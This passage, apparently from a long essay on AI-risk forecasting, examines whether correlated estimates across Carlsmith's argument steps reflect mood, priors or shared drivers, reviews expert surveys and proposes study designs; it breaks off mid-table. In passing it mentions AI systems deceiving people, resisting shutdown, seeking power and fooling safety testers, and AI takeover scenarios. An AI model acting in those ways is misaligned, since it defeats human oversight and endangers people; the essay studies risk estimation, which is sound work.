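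Their survey also shows how far a general sense of danger affects expert judgment. Toxicologists' average ratings of the 29 hazards correlated at 0.42 with agreement that society has seen only the "tip of the iceberg" of chemical risks, but at only 0.14 with judgments of how toxic a particular rubber additive was. The toxicologists made those judgments after reading a summary of test results. A general sense of danger could therefore account for about 18% of the variation in the broad opinion but only 2% in the technical judgment. Random error in single ratings may have weakened both correlations.

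*Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) likewise found that the technical judgments of toxicologists in Canada were associated with their employers, gender and general worldviews. Forecasters judging Carlsmith's later steps have no test results to read, so their answers may be more like the opinion about icebergs than the judgment about rubber.

### Motive or prior belief

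Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argued that common experimental designs often can't show that political motives bias people's reasoning. In a typical experiment, Democrats and Republicans assess a study whose conclusion suits one party, and each side finds the study more convincing when the conclusion suits its own. But that conclusion also fits what people on that side already believed. An interview with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe?*, covers the possibility that "plain old boring prior beliefs" explain such results. People can reasonably doubt evidence that conflicts with their beliefs without any political motive, as when someone sees a thermometer reading 35°C on a snowy day and suspects that it is broken.

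The same reasoning could produce the toxicologists' answers. Suppose that Helen and Ivan both think there is a 50% chance that animal tests are always right about humans, and a 50% chance that they are no better than tossing a coin. Helen has spent her career testing a company's mostly harmless products, and thinks that 10% of chemicals cause cancer in people. Ivan thinks that 40% do. When a test finds that a new chemical causes cancer, Helen's probability that such tests are reliable becomes

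(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17%,

while Ivan's, by the same sum, falls only to 44%. If the test had cleared the chemical, Helen's trust would have risen to 64% and Ivan's to 55%. Helen would look biased, because she trusts reassuring tests and doubts alarming ones, but she and Ivan have followed exactly the same rule.

Helen could still be biased. Her 10% may have come from wishful thinking, or she may have taken the job because she already thought chemicals were safe. Similarly, an AI engineer who dismisses an experiment in which a model deceives people might be protecting her shares, or she might have spent years correcting such faults without much trouble. Her reaction is consistent with either explanation.

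### AI researchers by employer

In surveys, AI researchers in universities and industry differ less than the American toxicologists did. In Field's survey, academics and people in industry gave almost the same average rating on a five-point scale (3.35 and 3.36) to the statement that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. People in industry were more likely to see future AIs as tools without goals (3.50 compared with 3.09), but slightly less likely to say that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI (2.71 compared with 2.93). They were also the least likely to think that safety work wastes time. If their employers' interests had biased them towards reassurance, they should have been more reassuring on all four questions.

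Safety researchers differed much more from both groups on some questions, averaging only 1.29 on whether we can always turn AI off. But on self-preservation they averaged 3.71, not far above the others. The samples for all these comparisons were small, with at most about 18 people from industry and ten safety researchers.

In a far larger survey, researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, and that the proportion was again similar in universities and industry. But the question didn't measure probability. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction might still worry most about criminals misusing AI.

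Industry employment is also a crude measure of financial interest. A data scientist at a supermarket chain would count as working in industry in either survey, but she has much less to lose from strict limits on advanced AI than an engineer who owns shares in the company building it.

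## How one person's estimates move when something changes

An engineer's temperament, shareholdings and habits with numbers change little between January and June, so if her estimates change, something else is probably the cause. Subtracting her January log-odds for a step from her June log-odds removes the personal factor of the one-factor model and everything else that stayed fixed.

Suppose Julia's gloom always adds 1.2 to the log-odds of her answers. In January the evidence on one step supports 30%, so she says 59%. By June it supports 45%, and she says 73%. Both answers are too high, but she has moved by 0.65 in log-odds, the same amount as a forecaster with no gloom would have.

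Some habits still distort the difference between one person's two answers. Someone who never goes above 80% can't show a rise from there, and someone who pulls every answer toward 50% will show changes that are too small. The difference also contains the noise in both answers. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast of when AI will automate programming, described their own forecasts, then corrected the description after a closer look and said their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

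Comparing a person's earlier and later answers doesn't cancel out a change in mood. If Julia lost her job in May, all six of her answers might be higher in June for that reason alone. One way to avoid this is to ask her for two estimates at once, such as one assuming a certain event happens and one assuming it doesn't, so that the same mood affects both.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the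 project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Institute published its findings in 2024, and a related paper, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the Institute defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth when measured in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds.

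Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. These three had changed their minds about how society would respond, which is a reason to lower the estimate for disempowerment in particular.

The 2022 tournament had also persuaded few people, and researchers in other fields can be just as hard to persuade. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result for AI, because both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

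Each side may have had a general outlook that evidence couldn't shift. Or the two sides' models of AI may have given similar predictions for the next few years and different ones for later, so that no evidence available in 2023 would settle the disagreement.

The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems capable of operating on their own, including avoiding attempts to shut them down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

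The participants could have produced that figure without being stubborn, because a consistent forecaster can't expect her estimate to move in a particular direction. If she did, she should move it now. Suppose Julia puts the risk at 20% and Karl puts it at 1%, and both give a 50% chance to some warning event. If it happens, they will move to 30% and 1.5%, and if it doesn't, to 10% and 0.5%. The gap between them will be 28.5 or 9.5 points, which averages 19, the same as today.

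Julia and Karl can expect to converge only if they disagree about whether the event will happen. If Karl gave it a 10% chance and would move to 5.5% or 0.5% depending on whether it happened, Julia would expect an average gap of 17 points and Karl would expect 11. The 5% figure may therefore partly reflect that the two groups had similar expectations for the years before 2030. The most and least worried participants in the tournament also gave similar answers to its shorter-run questions.

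Many participants named events that would change their minds. For at least half of each group, at least one question was 5–10% as informative, or more, as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. The Institute gave two examples of a question that informative, each about an event that is 20% likely. A concerned person at 25% would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% would rise to 3.4% if a different event happened and drop to 0.4% if it didn't. People with a fixed outlook shouldn't expect one event to cut their estimate by three-quarters or triple it, though people may be poor judges of how they would react.

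### Where the two groups differed

The Institute identified four main disagreements:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

These overlap with several of Carlsmith's steps. The two groups also started from different assumptions about the world. Sceptics thought it usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants thought of what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents as humans spread.

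Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help to forecast the future. This difference could make estimates correlate even without a mood or a shared driver. Someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments has a reason to lower every estimate based on one, and would probably still distrust them after hearing more of them for eight weeks.

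The groups' estimates were much closer when the Institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including the loss of half the world's population and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median probability that AI would cause such harm was 40% among the concerned participants and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group's figure is twice its estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics' figure is 250 times theirs.

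People who were simply cheerful about AI would be unlikely to give severe harm a 30% chance, so that estimate is good evidence that much of the disagreement was about timing and how bad the outcome would be. However, the Institute changed the deadline and the outcome at the same time. Nobody knows much about the year 3000, and people with little to go on may give estimates closer to the middle of the scale whatever their outlook.

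### Events that would change a forecast

In a separate project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure how much an earlier event would change a long-run forecast. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change that probability considerably. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with clear answers.

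Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how much they would change their extinction estimates if it happened or if it didn't. The researchers combined these answers into a *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster should expect their extinction estimate to change once they learn whether the event happened. An event that would greatly change a forecast still scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. The scores in the table are percentages of the maximum possible value, which would come from learning whether AI will cause extinction.

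| Event | Deadline | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement or other basic freedoms | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost of over $5 million | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

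The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. For events due by 2030, questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones. But even the best of them would have left these forecasters with most of their uncertainty, which fits the idea that the decisive disagreements are about later events. The scores are rough because there were only eight forecasters, all relatively sceptical, and they gave some answers very quickly.

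Superforecasters expected to learn most from concrete harms, while the experts put more weight on how capable AI becomes and whether anyone has aligned it. McCaslin and colleagues considered the evidence for this difference weak. If it is real, a sudden advance in AI research could alarm the experts but leave superforecasters' estimates unchanged until AI caused harm. An observer might then wrongly conclude that the superforecasters would stay optimistic whatever happened.

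Asking an expert how an event would change her forecast also reveals dependence between events in her own model, which a correlation between people can't. For example, she might say that the absence of an aligned AGI in 2070 would raise her extinction estimate. But she may be wrong about how she would react, because in a calm interview she can't feel the alarm that a real disaster would cause, and that alarm might lead her to raise her other estimates too.

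### The same people in two scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance of a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI. Forecasters answered for different scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians from the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

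| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.7 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 1.7 |

The experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century five times as likely. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. The medians don't show how much each person's estimate changed, and the scenarios affect more than one step, because dangerous systems might never exist in the slow world. Still, a fixed attitude to AI would not by itself make two answers from the same survey differ.

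Imagining a frightening world could have made the panel more pessimistic in every answer about it. Their estimates for catastrophes from any cause provide a rough check. In the rapid scenario, the experts' median was 15% by 2100, of which AI accounted for 10 points, leaving 5 for everything else. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. If the median AI risk of 2% was 30% of the total, the total was 6.7%, leaving 4.7 points for everything else.

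The estimated risk from other causes seems to have barely changed. Medians don't strictly combine this way, but if the scenario had made forecasters gloomier in general, their estimates of both AI risk and other risks should have risen. Fear of AI in particular could still have contributed to the fivefold rise.

The experts also expected Americans to report $46 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, an increase of about half. They expected faster AI to make things worse here too, but the size of the change depended on the subject.

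The scenarios also suggest how much of the disagreement about catastrophe could come from disagreement about AI progress. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned and sceptical medians were 5.3 apart in log-odds. Even if every concerned participant had assumed rapid progress and every sceptic slow progress, a shift as large as the panel's would account for only about a third of that gap. This comparison mixes different people and definitions of catastrophe, but it suggests that the two groups would have remained far apart even if they had agreed about how fast AI would improve.

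### One forecaster, a year apart

Few people publish separate estimates for the steps of an argument and later revisit them. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* (2026), a forecaster revisits the probabilities they gave a year earlier to 11 claims, each of which, if true, would offer a way to avoid catastrophe. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, had collected the claims. They include that advanced AI isn't coming soon and that intelligence brings moral goodness.

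Over the year, the forecaster's overall estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%. The answers to the separate claims didn't all move the same way, which suggests that the rise wasn't just a change of mood. The forecaster became more confident that advanced AI would come soon and less confident that intelligent systems would be good, but saw the same prospects for solving alignment. The estimated chance that people would spot a dangerous AI and stop it rose to 30%, because recent failures had been gradual enough to give warning and had made companies and governments pay attention.

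Misbehaviour by AI systems had therefore moved two of the forecaster's answers in opposite directions. It was evidence that clever machines needn't behave well, but it also served as a warning that made a response more likely. A general outlook would explain this poorly. The forecaster did mention that their "vibes" about the foundations of ethics had shifted, so feeling may have played some part in one answer.

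Together the revised answers raised the probability calculated from the argument only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Most of the rise in the overall estimate came from a change in method. The forecaster had previously cut the calculated figure by more than a factor of ten, partly because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. In 2026 the only remaining adjustment was to give 60% of the weight to the panel's superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%:

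0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Applied to the previous year's 37.5%, the new method would have given 15.5%. So the new method accounts for about 12 points of the 14-point change, and the claims for only about 2. A change in whom to trust can be well reasoned, but the forecaster called the 60% largely arbitrary, and mood could influence a number like that more than a claim about evidence.

Despite their low figure, the superforecasters thought AI was likely to cause serious harm. In the same wave of the panel, they gave a median chance of 70% that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%.

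### The timeline revision of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published an investigation of how fast AI was improving at Anthropic, a leading developer. METR estimated that scores on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

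Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any further change. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

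They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the revision, which followed a specific surprise. They calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

It is harder to tell whether their views on the other steps also moved. The forecasts in their summary concern dates. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and that relying on a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. These views are more alarming now that such an AI seems near, but they may not be new. Both Lifland and Kokotajlo had already put alignment difficulty at 75% when they reviewed Carlsmith's report.

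Kokotajlo's overall estimates had also changed little by the summer. As a reviewer he gave a total of 65%, and in July 2026 he gave 70%. Hamamoto (2026) explains that the 70% was the chance of a vast catastrophe in which AI systems take control. The headline had led some people to think it was the chance of human extinction. The definitions behind the two estimates differ somewhat, but the figures are only 0.2 apart in log-odds. The July estimate is too early to show how the METR report affected his view of the overall risk.

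His mood did change in November. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reported that he wrote of feeling fear, sadness and anger when he shared the new forecast. Because his evidence and his mood changed together, comparing his estimates from before and after couldn't separate their effects. The mood seems to have followed the conclusion, in the order Henderson proposed, but it could still affect his next estimates.

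### Timing and danger

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave two estimates that month in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down, and described the risk of an AI takeover within the year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply at least about a 30% chance that superintelligence built within the year would lead to a takeover.

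A forecaster could reach such a figure without changing any opinion about alignment. Suppose that a year ago Laura gave superintelligence a 3% chance of arriving within twelve months, and takeover a 30% chance if it did. Her estimate of the risk of takeover for that year was about 1%. If she now gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within twelve months and keeps the 30%, her estimate rises about tenfold, to 10%, because of a change in one step.

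News about timing should have less effect on estimates for a longer period. If an expert shared the panel's medians for 2100 and ignored intermediate rates of progress, raising her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise her estimate of the overall risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. If her estimate rose to 30% instead, the news about timing alone could not explain the increase.

Some forecasters disputed how much METR's findings should change other estimates, even those about AI's abilities. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that the findings were evidence about AI automating AI research and didn't show that the resulting systems would surpass experts in every other field. That next advance might depend on real-world data that no amount of research inside a company can replace. Someone who thinks so would be wrong to raise both estimates by the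 same amount. Members of the AI Futures Project had a reason to raise both, because their model treats the advance as one more research milestone.

Many people changed their forecasts in the same fortnight, but they did not do so independently, which makes the changes weaker evidence. Cotra (2026) had pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the day after METR's report, that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She also called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, in a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, worried that some people were overreacting, but thought that many were belatedly accepting what companies had already said about their own progress.

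Participants in the adversarial collaboration had expected changes in their peers' views to influence their own. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would have changed their minds by 2030. The Institute thought participants were more likely to treat such a change as a sign of new evidence than to merely conform, but it couldn't separate the two explanations.

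If a forecaster raised several step estimates after the METR report, that alone would not be a sign of mood. Kokotajlo had long argued that catastrophe is more likely when society has less time to prepare, so shorter timelines gave him a reason to raise his estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If those estimates stayed the same, he might have thought the news was irrelevant to them, or he might not have reconsidered them while working on his timelines.

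The size of the change at each step would be more informative. If Clara, who gave a 10% chance that alignment was very hard, read a paper that raised her estimate to 50%, her answers would then match David's. The first would double, while the last two would hardly move. If she instead became gloomier in general, and this shifted every step equally in log-odds by enough to double her first answer, her sixth would also rise, from 90% to 97%.

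## Studies that could separate the explanations

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies with other aims, such as finding out how likely experts think a catastrophe is. To learn why forecasters' estimates correlate, researchers need questions and experiments for which the explanations predict different results. Several designs could work, and researchers could run most of them with existing panels.

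### A battery of mixed questions

The simplest design asks the same people many questions, only some of them about AI. Heninger sketched a set of questions about climate change. Besides the monsoon and American emissions, they covered how many people a 50 cm rise in sea level would displace, and how plants would grow if particles in the stratosphere scattered 2% of incoming sunlight. He thought public health would be another good field to check, and wanted to know whether people who are gloomy about one field are gloomy about others.

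A battery for AI risk could contain four kinds of question:

- steps of Carlsmith's argument, such as alignment difficulty and disempowerment
- dangers unrelated to AI, such as a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption
- neutral quantities, such as the height of the world's tallest building in 2040
- pairs of unwelcome events in which one makes the other less likely

The pairs may be the most informative. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that a war will soon halt most production of advanced chips, and the chance that AI will surpass experts in every field by 2030. Someone who fears AI would find both alarming, but the war would slow AI down. If everyone agrees that such AI has a 20% chance with the war and a 60% chance without it, a forecaster who gives the war 10% should give the AI

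0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 60% = 56%,

and one who gives the war 50% should give the AI 40%. A consistent view therefore makes the two answers correlate negatively, while general gloom would raise both.

A different pair of questions could help show whether forecasters' estimates reflect a feeling about AI in particular. Someone who simply dislikes AI might give high probabilities both to AI remaining too unreliable for most businesses in 2035 and to AI disempowering humanity by 2050, even though the first makes the second less likely on most views of how AI will develop.

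Researchers should avoid pairs of estimates if the expected sign of their correlation is in dispute, such as short timelines and fast takeoff. They should also avoid answers that must add up to 100%, because that constraint alone makes them correlate negatively.

Asteroids and volcanoes are better controls than pandemics or nuclear war, which forecasters may expect AI to affect. In the 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who attributed much of the total risk of catastrophe to AI often saw AI as involved in every path to catastrophe.

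That survey already includes some of the questions needed. The same people answered questions about AI catastrophe, catastrophe from any cause, cybercrime and the chance that large democracies would become authoritarian. The published highlights are mostly medians, but the individual answers could show how strongly gloom about one subject went with gloom about the others. The panel has more than 300 experts, enough to estimate a correlation to within about 0.11. No published survey appears to have covered both Carlsmith's steps and clearly unrelated dangers.

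### More than one way of asking

A battery can still mislead if every question uses the same scale. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that any score on a personality test reflects both the trait being measured and the method of measuring it. Telling the two apart takes at least two traits and at least two methods.

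One of their examples came from a study of attitudes toward authority. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to fathers and to bosses correlated at 0.64, as if people had one general attitude to authority. But attitudes to fathers in the interview correlated at only 0.19 with attitudes to bosses on a checklist of descriptive traits. In the interviews, attitudes to peers, who have no authority, also correlated with attitudes to fathers (0.65) and to bosses (0.76). Much of the apparent general attitude seems to have come from the interview itself. However, the checklist was very unreliable, so its correlations with anything would have been low.

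For AI forecasts, the steps take the place of traits. One method could be a stated probability, and another could be a series of choices between bets. Campbell and Fiske had four requirements, which translate as follows:

1. A person's answers to the same step should correlate clearly across methods.
2. That correlation should exceed the correlation between different steps measured by different methods.
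3. It should also exceed the correlation between different steps measured by the same method.
4. The same steps should go together whichever method the researchers use.

Campbell and Fiske thought that most measures of individual differences would fail the third requirement. If forecasts failed it too, the way people use the scale would probably explain much of the correlation between steps.

Researchers could easily vary the method by reversing the wording of some questions. Each forecaster would see a random selection of the steps reworded so that a high number means safety, and the rest in their original form. The researchers would then subtract the reversed answers from 100%, so that a high number always means danger. Belief and mood would shift the original and converted answers in the same direction, but a habit of giving high numbers would raise the original answers and lower the converted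 ones.

Suppose the average covariance between two steps, in log-odds, is 0.5 when both have the same form and 0.3 when their forms differ. Half the difference, 0.1, is due to the habit. The other 0.4 of the same-form covariance is due to belief, mood or anything else that doesn't change with the wording.

Questions with known answers would help reveal a reluctance to leave the middle of the scale. For example, estimates of the yearly chance of being struck by lightning would show how each person uses small numbers. Rewording doesn't reveal this reluctance, because someone who answers 50% to everything gives the same answer to both versions of a question.

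Changing how forecasters give their estimates does little to separate mood from a shared driver. A gloomy forecaster will presumably be gloomy whether she bets or states a probability, so researchers also need the tests that use unrelated dangers and opposed pairs.

### Holding the drivers fixed

If two step estimates correlate because of a shared driver, they should not correlate among forecasters who agree about that driver. Researchers could ask forecasters directly about timelines, the difficulty of alignment and the competence of institutions, which are the most likely drivers.

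Suitable questions already exist for both institutions and alignment. On institutions, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union will first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On alignment, McCaslin and colleagues wrote a question about whether, by 2070, there will be an AGI that does well on the leading alignment tests and that surveyed experts believe is aligned. This question is better than reusing Carlsmith's step on alignment difficulty, because the estimate for a step can't also be an independent measure of what caused it.

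The usual statistic is a *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between two answers after a third is held fixed. Suppose answers to two steps correlate at 0.49, and each correlates at 0.7 with answers about the driver. The partial correlation is then

(0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7²) = 0.

The figures would be exactly the same if the answers about the driver expressed only mood, and mood correlated at 0.7 with each step. So although the driver seems to explain all of the correlation between the steps, mood could explain it equally well. A gloomy person is likely to think that alignment is hard and institutions are incompetent for the same reason that she gives high estimates for the steps, so holding those answers fixed also holds her mood fixed.

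A correlation that remains after controlling for answers to the question about the driver is also ambiguous. If that question measured people's real beliefs poorly, so that answers to it correlated at only 0.49 with each step, the partial correlation would be 0.33 even if those beliefs were the only cause.

A study could avoid much of this trouble by telling forecasters what to assume about alignment. Everyone could estimate the later steps twice, first assuming that independent testers agree in 2030 that the leading AI systems are aligned, and then assuming the testers agree that they are not. If forecasters disagree only about alignment, they should give similar answers under each assumption, and the correlation between their estimates for the later steps should weaken. If their answers also reflect a general mood that stays the same under both assumptions, optimists and pessimists would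 still differ. However, people may interpret the same assumption differently. For example, a pessimist may imagine that the AI systems have fooled the testers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey already holds one possible driver of the correlation fixed, by asking forecasters to assume a given speed of AI progress. Even when they assumed the same speed, forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected earlier warning events to prompt protective rules.

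*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's effects on the economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how fast it would arrive. If the same is true of disagreement about catastrophe, researchers will have to hold assumptions about alignment and institutions constant, as well as timelines, before they can say that a correlation remains after accounting for its likely causes.

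### Strong evidence about one step

A randomised experiment can change forecasters' estimates for one step and show which of their other estimates change as a result. Randomly chosen forecasters would read strong new evidence about that step, and the rest would read something irrelevant. Beforehand, everyone would record how much a change in their estimate for that step should change each of their other estimates. If they reason from a consistent model, only the estimates they said were linked should change. If the evidence works through a feeling about AI, their estimates for all the AI steps should move in the same direction. If it makes them gloomier in general, their estimates for unrelated risks, such as asteroid impacts, should rise too.

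The most useful evidence would give forecasters reason to raise their estimate for one step and lower their estimate for another. News of an expensive AI failure that engineers contained might raise a forecaster's estimate for power-seeking but lower her estimate for disempowerment, if she thinks such failures make people more careful. If the news only made her more alarmed in general, she would raise both estimates.

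*Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, by Coppock and Green, provides a template. They gave 7,706 people in three samples either nothing to read or one of four newspaper opinion pieces, on railways, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. All four criticised wasteful government or interference in markets, so a reader with a general view of government had a reason to apply the criticism to the other subjects. The pieces moved opinions on their own subjects by an average of 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the sample. Spillover to the other subjects averaged −1.7% of the direct effect (95% confidence interval −8% to 6%), according to the paper's *Errata*.

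One sample consisted of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and finance workers. Their views on different subjects correlated at 0.22 on average, compared with 0.06 and 0.00 in the samples of ordinary Americans, yet changing one view didn't detectably change the others. That result was imprecise, though, and didn't rule out a spillover of up to about 26%. Coppock and Green suggest that such people may learn to sound consistent because others chide them when they don't. Online forums where people criticise one another's forecasts could produce correlated estimates in the same way.

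Asking about links beforehand matters because beliefs that go together in a population may be unconnected in one person's mind. Grossmann's *How we connect our political beliefs* reports this as a finding of the political psychologist Mark Brandt. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt mapped the links between attitudes, then registered predictions about which attitudes would change and by how much. They tested the predictions in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each.

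If estimates for linked steps don't move, that is only weak evidence against a consistent model. People may accept new information about one belief without working out its consequences for others, an explanation that *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* calls promising. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* describes an experiment on 2,414 Americans in which some received facts about inequality with a cue pointing to related beliefs, and others received the facts alone. An experiment on AI risk could likewise prompt half the forecasters to reconsider each linked step. If estimates moved only among the prompted forecasters, that would suggest that people believe in the links but don't apply them unaided.

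The main practical difficulty is finding evidence strong enough to change forecasters' estimates, since eight weeks of debate hardly moved the participants in the adversarial collaboration. Researchers could tailor the evidence to the main reason each forecaster gives for an estimate. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, a language model identified the belief that each person described as central to an attitude, then argued against either that belief or another relevant one. Arguments against the central belief changed attitudes more, and for longer.

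Existing panels are barely large enough for such an experiment. One that split 300 experts into two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.19 standard deviations in estimates for a linked step, if earlier answers correlated at 0.8 with later ones. If the spillover were 45% as large as the direct effect, as it was for ratings of technologies, the evidence would have to shift estimates for the step it addresses by about 0.43 standard deviations. The articles had roughly that effect in their most responsive sample. With the panel's 1,400 members of the public, an effect less than half as large would be enough, but their answers might not resemble those of experts.

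### Separating the answers

Some of the correlation may arise because one answer influences the next as people fill in the survey. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends a way for companies to prevent this. A team lists the factors that matter to a decision, rates each one on its own evidence, and discusses the overall choice only when every rating is complete. This is meant to limit "excessive coherence", the tendency of people's mental pictures to be simpler and tidier than reality. For example, an investor impressed by a product demonstration might overrate the company's managers.

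Kahneman had tried something similar in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, including punctuality and sense of duty, instead of giving a single impression. The average of the six scores predicted later performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and the two combined predicted best.

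That result supports asking forecasters for all six steps first and a direct estimate of the total last. But the steps of AI risk can't be as separate as the army's traits, because each estimate must assume the earlier steps have happened. A procedure that discouraged forecasters from thinking about the earlier steps would remove real dependence from the estimates along with the halo effect.

Researchers could ask each person about only one step and compare the spread of answers with that in a group who answered all six. They couldn't calculate correlations between steps within the one-step group. If people who answer all six pull each estimate halfway toward their own average, as Grace did, and the six estimates were unrelated beforehand, the standard deviation of the estimates for each step falls by 39%. People who see only one step have no other estimates to pull it toward, so their answers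 should vary more. This test would miss any consistency that forecasters had built up over years of thinking about AI.

Alternatively, each person could answer different steps several weeks apart. Suppose answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment correlate at 0.50 when people give them together and at 0.30 when they give them six weeks apart. If answers to the same question, asked twice six weeks apart, correlated at 0.80, ordinary changes of mind might lower the 0.50 to about 0.40. The remaining drop, from 0.40 to 0.30, would suggest passing moods or a pull toward consistency within a session. A stable temperament or a shared driver could still produce a correlation after six weeks.

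The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could easily run this version because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that repeated surveys of one panel may help distinguish real changes of view from noise. Researchers would need to randomise the order of the steps so that news between surveys didn't always affect the same steps. They would also need to discourage people from looking up their old answers.

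### Asking about every combination

Carlsmith's questions do not cover what a forecaster would expect if an earlier step failed. A study could fill that gap by asking for the probability of every combination of outcomes for two steps, such as whether incentives to build dangerous systems will be strong and whether alignment will be difficult.

| Outcome | Olga | Quentin |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives and difficult alignment | 40% | 40% |
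| Strong incentives only | 10% | 10% |
| Difficult alignment only | 10% | 40% |
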